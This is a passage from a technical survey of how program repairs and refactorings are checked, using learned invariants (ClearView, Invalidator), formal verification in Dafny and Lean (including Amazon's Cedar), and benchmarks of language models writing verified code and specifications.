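All four patches prevent the attack, but 1 is not the real length of the string, and the object at position 0 may not be the one the page needed. Copying only what fits loses the rest of the data. In the last case, ClearView's patch was arguably better than the developers' patch, because Firefox displayed the image correctly and kept the feature.

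ClearView does not check whether the result is right. Suppose a different bug made the shop's program crash on every order below 60. The accidental invariant `total >= 60` would be violated before each crash and hold at all other times, so ClearView would select it and enforce it by raising the total to 60. The crashes would stop, but a customer with an order of 20 would pay 60. The 57 ordinary pages could not reveal such a mistake either, because the patches have nothing to correct when Firefox loads them.

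Qi and colleagues, who include one of ClearView's creators, later judged at least four of the nine successful patches correct. They point out that correct output was never the aim, and that for some attack pages it is unclear what the correct output is. Perkins and colleagues recommend this kind of repair for programs that must stay available and can tolerate some variation in their results, such as search services. They consider it less suitable for a compiler, where one wrong value can spoil everything that follows.

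### Invariants as a test of patches

Learned invariants can also help detect overfitting patches. The simplest method runs Daikon on the patched program and on the developers' fixed version, and rejects the patch if any invariant differs. In an early study by Yang and Yang, 92 of 96 plausible patches changed the program's invariants differently from the correct patches. However, a useful check must also accept correct patches that differ from the developers' version.

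*A Comprehensive Study of Automatic Program Repair on the QuixBugs Benchmark* (Ye, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) used 40 short programs, each with a bug on a single line. A later version tried the simple method on 338 plausible patches, of which 53.3% were overfitting. The method classified 58.3% of the patches correctly, only slightly better than the 53.3% that rejecting every patch would have achieved. Two methods that ran generated tests against the fixed program classified 98.2% and 80.8% correctly. However, this comparison favours tests, because short programs are easy to test thoroughly.

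Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues (2023), in *Invalidator*, refined the method by separating the invariants that a patch should keep from those it should break. Let pass(*X*) be the invariants that Daikon learns when version *X* runs the tests that the buggy program already passed, and fail(*X*) those it learns from the tests that the buggy program failed. Then

keep = pass(buggy) ∩ pass(fixed)

break = fail(buggy) \ fail(fixed).

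Invalidator rejects a patch if, on the passing tests, the patched code lacks an invariant that the buggy and fixed versions share. It also rejects a patch if, on the failing tests, the patched code still has an invariant that holds in the buggy version but not in the fixed one. If neither happens, a classifier compares the text of the patched code with the buggy and fixed versions and estimates whether the patch is overfitting.

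Le-Cong and colleagues assembled 885 patches but used most of them to train and tune the classifier. The results come from the other 139 patches, all for Java programs:

| Method | Overfitting patches caught, of 109 | Correct patches rejected, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject if any invariant differs | 59 (54%) | 7 (23%) |
| Invalidator, invariants only | 56 (51%) | 2 (7%) |
| Invalidator, text classifier only | 74 (68%) | 3 (10%) |
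| Invalidator, both parts | 86 (79%) | 3 (10%) |
| Generated tests (RGT) | 70 (64%) | 5 (17%) |

Sorting the invariants reduced the false alarms from seven to two and lost only three detections. But the text classifier caught more overfitting patches than the invariants did, and combining the two caught 12 more than the classifier alone. The false-alarm rates are rough because they are based on only 30 correct patches. Invalidator's detection rate was much lower, at 35%, in the comparison by Williams and colleagues.

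One patch that Invalidator caught came from Kali, the tool that only removes code. A method in a Java mathematics library was supposed to repeat a calculation until the answer settled, but it never stopped. Kali made it return after one round. In both the buggy and fixed versions, Daikon learned that the number of rounds increases during a call. In Kali's version, it learned that the number increases by exactly one. Invalidator rejected the patch because the original invariant was missing from the list for Kali's version.

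Invalidator was right to reject Kali's patch, but the patch hadn't broken that invariant, because a number that goes up by one still increases. Daikon had replaced the invariant with a narrower one, and Invalidator checks only for an equivalent. It could reject a correct patch for the same reason if the patch made some value more regular.

Another example shows the risk of relying on the developers' version. A method that fits a bell curve to data stopped with an error when the estimated width was negative. The tool Nopol weakened the check that raised the error. Generated tests missed the fault, but Invalidator detected that the patched program passed a later method the same type of object as the buggy program did, while the developers' version passed a different type. That type is a detail of the developers' solution, and another correct fix might have kept the old one.

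Invalidator cannot distinguish the shop's three patches either. On the shop's three tests, patches A, B and C receive the same inputs and return the same prices, so Daikon learns the same invariants at the start and end of the function. When a wrong patch passes its tests, invariants can reveal it only if it changes some other value that Daikon records, such as the number of rounds or the type of object.

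### Which invariants a repair should break

The shop's four runs satisfy `result == total`, `result <= total` and `total >= 60`. A correct repair has to break the equality but keep the price at or below the total, and the lower limit of 60 has nothing to do with the requirement. Daikon's records contain no information that distinguishes these three invariants.

ClearView gets the missing information from its monitors, which identify certain runs as failures. This works only if the failure sets off a monitor and violates an invariant learned from normal runs. A missing discount sets off no monitor, and it violates no invariant because the equality holds on the wrongly priced orders as well as the others. Invalidator gets the information from the developers' fix, which does not exist yet for a new bug.

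A reproduction test gives part of the answer. The shop's test expects a member to pay 180 for an order of 200, so the equality can't always hold. But the test doesn't determine what should replace the equality, and patches A, B and C all break the equality in that case. A tool could list the invariants that a patch breaks and ask a developer whether each was supposed to change, but the developer would still need to know the requirement.

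### Invariants for refactoring

A refactoring should preserve all observable behaviour, including bugs, so nobody has to decide which invariants about that behaviour to break. If both versions run on the same inputs, even invariants that hold only for those inputs will hold for both, because equivalent versions return the same values. Invariants about internal variables are less reliable, since a refactoring may legitimately rename or remove those variables.

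The same approach can work for some repairs. Le-Cong and colleagues suggest that, when a recent change introduced the bug, the version before that change could take the place of the developers' fix. That version would show how the damaged feature used to behave, but not whether any new behaviour the change was meant to add is correct.

When both versions can run on the same inputs, comparing their outputs directly catches at least as many differences as comparing invariants. Invariants are more useful as checks inside the new program, where they can test inputs that nobody tried on the old one. For example, the shop's `recent_orders` function returns a customer's last *n* orders. From runs with *n* = 1 and *n* = 3, Daikon could learn that the function never returns more than *n* orders. If a refactoring deletes the special case for zero, the function returns every order when *n* is 0. The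 check would detect the error the first time a page requested zero orders, although no earlier run had used that value.

Accidental invariants become a problem again here because real customers supply new inputs. If the shop also turned `total >= 60` into a check, an ordinary order of 20 would set off an alarm, and a developer would have to work out that the alarm was false.

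## Cedar and the use of formal specifications

Daikon infers conditions from how a program has behaved, which may not be what its developers intended. A developer can instead write the intended conditions in a formal language and use a tool to prove that the code always meets them. Such a proof covers every permitted input, including the order of exactly 100 that the shop's three tests leave out. But it covers only the conditions in the specification, which can be wrong or incomplete.

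### What a proof covers

A function's specification usually has a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the required result. In Dafny, the programming language with a built-in verifier that *AxDafny* (2026) uses, the keywords are `requires` and `ensures`. The shop's pricing function with patch A would look like this:

```dafny
method Price(total: real, member: bool) returns (p: real)
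  requires total >= 0.0
  ensures member && total >= 100.0 ==> p == 0.9 * total
  ensures !(member && total >= 100.0) ==> p == total
{
  if member && total >= 100.0 { p := 0.9 * total; }
  else { p := total; }
}
```

The symbol `==>` means "implies". Dafny turns the code and its specification into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Here the solver looks for a total of at least 0 that makes the price break a postcondition. No such total exists for patch A, and establishing this proves that the patch meets the specification. Patch B uses `total > 100.0`, so a member's order of 100 breaks the first postcondition and Dafny rejects the patch.

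Logicians write the claim as {*P*} *C* {*Q*}. This means that if an input satisfies the precondition *P* and the program *C* finishes, the output satisfies the postcondition *Q* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, *VerusEval*, 2026). The shop's proof doesn't cover refunds because the precondition excludes negative totals, but code in another language could still call the function with a negative total. If *P* can never be true, or *Q* is always true, every program satisfies the claim.

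A postcondition can also be too weak without being empty. One example is the weak sorting rule mentioned earlier, which requires only that the result `r` be in order:

```dafny
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
```

Dafny would prove that a function which always returns an empty list is correct for every input, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. Adding `ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)` rules that function out by requiring each value to occur as often in the result `r` as in the original list `s`.

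The two conditions together allow only one result for a list of numbers, but they allow several for a list of orders sorted by price, because two orders with the same price can appear in either sequence. A refactoring that swapped them would still pass the verifier, even if a web page relied on the old sequence.

### Cedar's model and its production code

Cedar is Amazon's language for writing access policies. One policy might permit people to read a shared to-do list if they are among its readers, and another might forbid interns to create lists. Cedar's authoriser allows a request if at least one `permit` policy applies and no `forbid` policy does. A mistake in the authoriser could expose private data.

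*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team guards against such mistakes. They wrote a short, readable model of Cedar in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, and proved theorems about it. They wrote the production code separately in Rust. They run both on millions of random inputs and look for differences.

The team did not deploy the Lean model itself because Lean turns programs into C code, which is hard to debug and does not protect against memory errors. Tools for proving Rust code directly could not yet handle enough of the language. Amazon engineers did deploy the verified version of another authorisation engine. According to *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization*, they wrote a new engine in Dafny, compiled it to Java and compared its behaviour against 10<sup>15</sup> samples from production.

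The table gives the size of Cedar's parts in lines of code. The evaluator works out whether a single policy applies, and the validator checks policies for type errors before anyone uses them.

| Part | Lean model | Lean proofs | Production Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and authoriser | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser | none | none | 4,114 |
| Shared sets and maps | 244 | 681 | none |
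| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

According to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, the model and proofs took six months. One theorem is that a `forbid` policy always overrides a `permit` policy, and another is that the order of policies never affects the decision. The hardest theorem, which accounts for most of the validator's proof lines, is that a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error.

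The team found four bugs while working on the proofs, all in the validator. Lean requires a proof that every recursive function finishes, and when the team tried to write one, they found that the validator could run forever on certain policies. Random testing had missed this bug because it almost never generates such a policy.

Comparing the Rust code with the model exposed another ten bugs. In one, the Rust code accepted octal numbers in IP addresses and the model rejected them. Octal notation is risky there because one program may read `010` as 8 and another as 10.

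A difference between the two versions does not show which one is wrong. In another case, the model wrongly rejected `::`, a valid address in the newer IPv6 format. The two versions also gave different lengths for a string, because length can be counted in bytes, characters or several units in between. The team decided that any answer would confuse users and removed the feature.

Property-based tests of only the Rust code found 11 more bugs, including one that made the formatter delete comments. Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random testing missed. Some involved malformed policies, which the generators did not produce, and others were in functions that no test called. The most worrying was in the Rust evaluator's `in` operation, which checks whether someone belongs to a group.

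### When somebody changes the Rust code

The theorems are about the model, so a developer can rewrite the Rust code without changing the proofs. If a developer sped up the authoriser by making it stop at the first `permit` policy that applies, it would allow some requests that a later `forbid` policy should block. The theorem about `forbid` would still be true of the model, but a random input with both kinds of policy would show that the Rust code no longer matches the model.

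That depends on the generators. In the 2024 set-up, two of the three generators for the authoriser produced only one policy at a time, so they could not expose this fault. The third produced several policies and would have caught it, although it had not found any bugs by then.

By 2026 the comparison ran for about 12 hours every night, according to *Verifying Cedar Policy’s correctness with property-based and differential response testing* (Käldström, 2026). The team does not release a version until it passes. They also run a reduced set of the generated inputs as ordinary regression tests on each change. This set has made it feasible to rewrite the whole authoriser in Go.

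When the team changes Cedar's behaviour on purpose, they also have to change the model, or the tests that compare the two will fail. *Cedar* (2024) credits these tests with forcing the team to keep the model and proofs up to date. A developer therefore cannot easily change a modelled decision by accident. But if the code and the model contain the same misunderstanding, they will agree, and only a theorem that conflicts with it can expose the mistake.

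Cedar's parser has no model to compare it with, so a rewritten parser gets only property-based tests. This comparison also doesn't protect against an application that sends Cedar the wrong user's name, or against a policy that grants access to the wrong people.

### Proving that old and new code agree

For a refactoring, the old version can replace a full specification, and a tool can try to prove that the new version gives the same results. No tool can settle this for every pair of programs, but Cedar's designers limited the language so that a tool can always determine whether two sets of policies are equivalent. An SMT solver looks for a request that one set allows and the other denies. If none exists, the sets are equivalent, so an administrator can tidy up a company's policies without changing anyone's access.

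*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves in Lean that this comparison finds every difference and reports no false ones, if the solver is correct. On Cedar's published examples, the median query took under 40 milliseconds to solve. An equivalence check can also grade policies written by a language model, if a correct policy exists to compare them with. In *AutoCedar* (2026), 66.0% of the policies that a model wrote directly were equivalent to the correct one. This rose to 89.0% when the model could revise its policies using feedback from Cedar's own checking tools.

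For general-purpose code, the best-known tool of this kind is Alive2, which checks optimisations made by the compiler framework LLVM. It checks each result against the original code, an approach called translation validation, rather than trying to prove that the optimiser is always right. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) describes how Alive2 turns both versions into logical constraints for a solver, and where this falls short.

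The main difficulty is loops. Alive2 unrolls each loop, replacing it with a fixed number of copies of its body. If it makes eight copies, it can miss a fault that appears only on the ninth pass. More copies cover more passes, but they soon make the formula too hard to solve. A proof for 32-bit integers also does not cover other sizes.

Researchers have used Alive2 to check code that language models rewrote to run faster. *VecTrans* (2025) lists four possible outcomes: the versions are equivalent, they differ, the solver runs out of time, or the check fails with an error. Only the first proves equivalence, and a timeout is not evidence that the code is wrong. In *LLM-Vectorizer* (2024), a model rewrote loops to process several array elements at once. One rewritten loop matched the original's results in tests, but Alive2 then showed that the two were not equivalent.

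*LLM-Vectorizer* assumes that the number of elements divides evenly into groups, which keeps the proofs manageable. With groups of eight, an array of ten leaves two elements over, and the proofs do not cover how the code handles them.

### Language models that write proofs

Until recently, proofs took far more work than code. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that the engineers who verified the seL4 operating-system kernel spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. The post then describes an attempt to prove that the decoding tables in a small decompressor, written in Lean, were always well formed. Several language models proved this in about 20 minutes, though they first had to restructure the code that builds the tables.

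In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked them to write code with a proof that it met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. VeriContest, a harder benchmark released in May 2026, has about a thousand programming-contest problems in Rust. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 92.18% of them on its first attempt. Given both the code and the specification, it wrote an accepted proof for only 13.95%.

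Five months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs for every problem. The researchers restated the problems as 1,325 theorems in Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a number. The code does this in a loop, moving one digit at a time from the old number to the new one. A loop can run any number of times, so the proof needs a condition that stays true on every pass. The condition Claude found is that appending the remaining digits to the new number in reverse order always gives the final answer. This is an invariant like those that Daikon infers from test runs, but Lean checks that it always holds.

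The two VeriContest results are not directly comparable. GPT-5.5 had one attempt with Verus, while Claude worked in Lean and could test drafts without limit and make up to 40 official submissions. Serbanuta and colleagues also make the verifier they were testing. But Lean alone does not explain the improvement, because Claude Opus 5.5 failed on only one of the 50 problems with the longest proofs when they gave it the benchmark's original Verus task. In a sample of ten theorems, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, and its successor Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at most settings.

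Machine-written proofs also became far longer in 2026. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Mathematicians had agreed for centuries on what that theorem states, but nobody has written an equally precise statement of what most software should do.

### Correct proofs of the wrong specification

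A successful proof can mean very little when the model also writes the specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny. On one set of simple Python tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved only basic facts about them, such as that the program finishes, and nothing about whether its answer is right. The example in the system's prompt had no postcondition either, so the model was following its instructions.

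Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires every component's postcondition to refer to a separate specification. On two Rust benchmarks, 11.48% and 14.82% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. To illustrate the problem, they describe a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result not be negative. A function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies that specification.

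In *VerusEval*, Wang and colleagues examined 7,081 programs that older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, had written together with their specifications, and that Verus had accepted. They tried to prove each specification equivalent to a reference specification:

- Verus proved 46.8% of them equivalent.
- For about 24%, the researchers had firm evidence of a fault. Usually this was a particular case that the specification judged wrongly.
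- For about 29%, the only sign of trouble was a failed proof attempt, which leaves the question open.

One faulty specification was for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection. It required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the function could have returned [9] and still met the specification.

Wang and colleagues picked out 61 of the 762 reference specifications as suspicious and, on review, judged that 36 were probably defective. After they restored a missing guarantee to one reference, it matched ten of the 11 model-written specifications that it had previously failed to match. A mismatch is therefore a reason to inspect both the model's specification and the reference.

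*SWE-Proof* applies formal specifications to program repair, providing them for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One task concerns a Matplotlib histogram whose top was cut off because the program miscalculated the plot's boundaries. The specification requires every point to lie inside the boundaries and each side to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, a patch that made every plot's boundaries enormous would pass.

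When Claude Opus 4.8 received these specifications, it resolved 95.1% of the issues, compared with 85.0% without them. Part of that gain may come from extra information. The agents that wrote the specifications had seen the developers' fix and the hidden tests, so they could settle points that the issue left open, although a separate check looked for specifications that gave the fix away.

Claude resolved no more issues when it had to write its own specification and prove its patch against it than when it worked without one. Only 56% of these specifications passed an audit, and most of the others covered just part of the required behaviour. *SWE-Proof* also reports that 92% of the specifications from unresolved issues failed the audit, compared with 51% of those from resolved ones. Both rates are higher than the overall failure rate of 44%, so they presumably come from a different count,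 but the link between a poor specification and a failed repair is plausible.

### Lahiri's case for formalising intent

Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that making AI-written code reliable depends more on improving specifications than on improving code generation. Language models produce code faster than people can review it, and the code looks right even when it doesn't do what the user meant. A request to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or dropping both. Lahiri wants tools that translate such requests into conditions a machine can check, from a few tests to full specifications.

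The main obstacle is that only the user can decide whether a specification is right, and users make mistakes. Lahiri gives the example of a Dafny specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It requires every element of the result to be in both lists and allows no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. An automated check exposed the gap by changing the outputs of known examples and testing whether the specification rejected them.

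Lahiri also describes TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs, finds inputs that give different results and asks the user whether a proposed result is right. For the shop, a good question would be whether a member's order of 100 should cost 90, since the answer separates patch A from patches B and C. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The tasks were small, and the method uses a lot of resources when each candidate is a large program.

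Changes to existing software are among the problems that Lahiri lists as unsolved, because a specification must then cover both what should change and what should stay. For the shop's repair, the second postcondition can express the conditional equivalence described earlier, by requiring the old function's result wherever the discount does not apply:

```dafny
ensures !(member && total >= 100.0) ==> p == OldPrice(total, member)
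```

Nobody then has to write out the right price for those orders.

In *Properties for the People*, Pierce (2026) agrees that natural language is too imprecise, but prefers executable properties like those in property-based testing. He also insists that AI tools should not write specifications by themselves, and the audit in *SWE-Proof* supports his caution. Lahiri's proposal includes questions for the user, so Lahiri and Pierce differ mainly in how much they would leave to the model.

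ImperialViolet's author raises a different doubt, that proofs about larger systems may become too hard for models. Proof would then remain a bottleneck alongside specification. VeriContest cannot settle this, because its problems are short and self-contained. Its results do support Lahiri's view for small programs. GPT-5.5 wrote an adequate specification for only 48.31% of the problems, and Claude later proved every specification it received. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) also found that results depended on clear requirements. Its system did best, at 80.0%, on a benchmark whose descriptions already named the functions and described each branch.

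### Faults outside the proof

Even a good specification leaves the surrounding code unproved. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, and proved that decompressing any compressed data under a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that a Claude agent fuzzed the library more than 105 million times. The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code but found two faults elsewhere.

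One bug was in the part that opens archive files, for which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file with an enormous declared data size made the program run out of memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. Every Lean proof about a running program assumes that this code works. A size calculation in it could overflow, causing the runtime to reserve a tiny buffer and then write far past its end.

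Trail of Bits found a bug in Lean that made a bogus short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear verified. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Serbanuta and colleagues guarded against accepting invalid proofs by rechecking every proof from scratch in a clean copy and listing the assumptions it used.

For repairs to existing software, the widest gap is often between the code in the proof and the code that runs. *SWE-Proof* proves its repairs in Lean or another verification language, but the repositories contain Python. Its pipeline compares the two versions on at least 100,000 generated inputs, though for Lean it has to use a Python translation that an agent wrote. *SWE-Proof* calls this the weakest link in the guarantee. When a repair calls unchanged functions, the pipeline also replaces them with assumptions, which it tests but does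 not prove.

Systems also depend on services and data that no proof covers. Kim (2026), in *Happiness U-Curve*, describes an authorisation system with a core that engineers had already verified. They still needed about 80 property checks to test its assumptions about the systems around it. Specifications also often leave out time limits. The shop's specification limits the price but not how long the function takes, and Cedar's proof shows that its functions finish but not how soon.

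Proofs also take time to write and maintain. Torlak's policy comparisons took 158 hours to model and 505 hours to prove. An earlier attempt in Dafny had produced about 8,000 lines of proof for only part of Cedar, and they were too fragile to maintain. With the newer, more modular proofs, a developer new to Lean added dates and times to the policy comparisons in eight days. Adding the same feature to Cedar's main model had taken 26 days, partly because the team had to resolve ambiguities in its written description.
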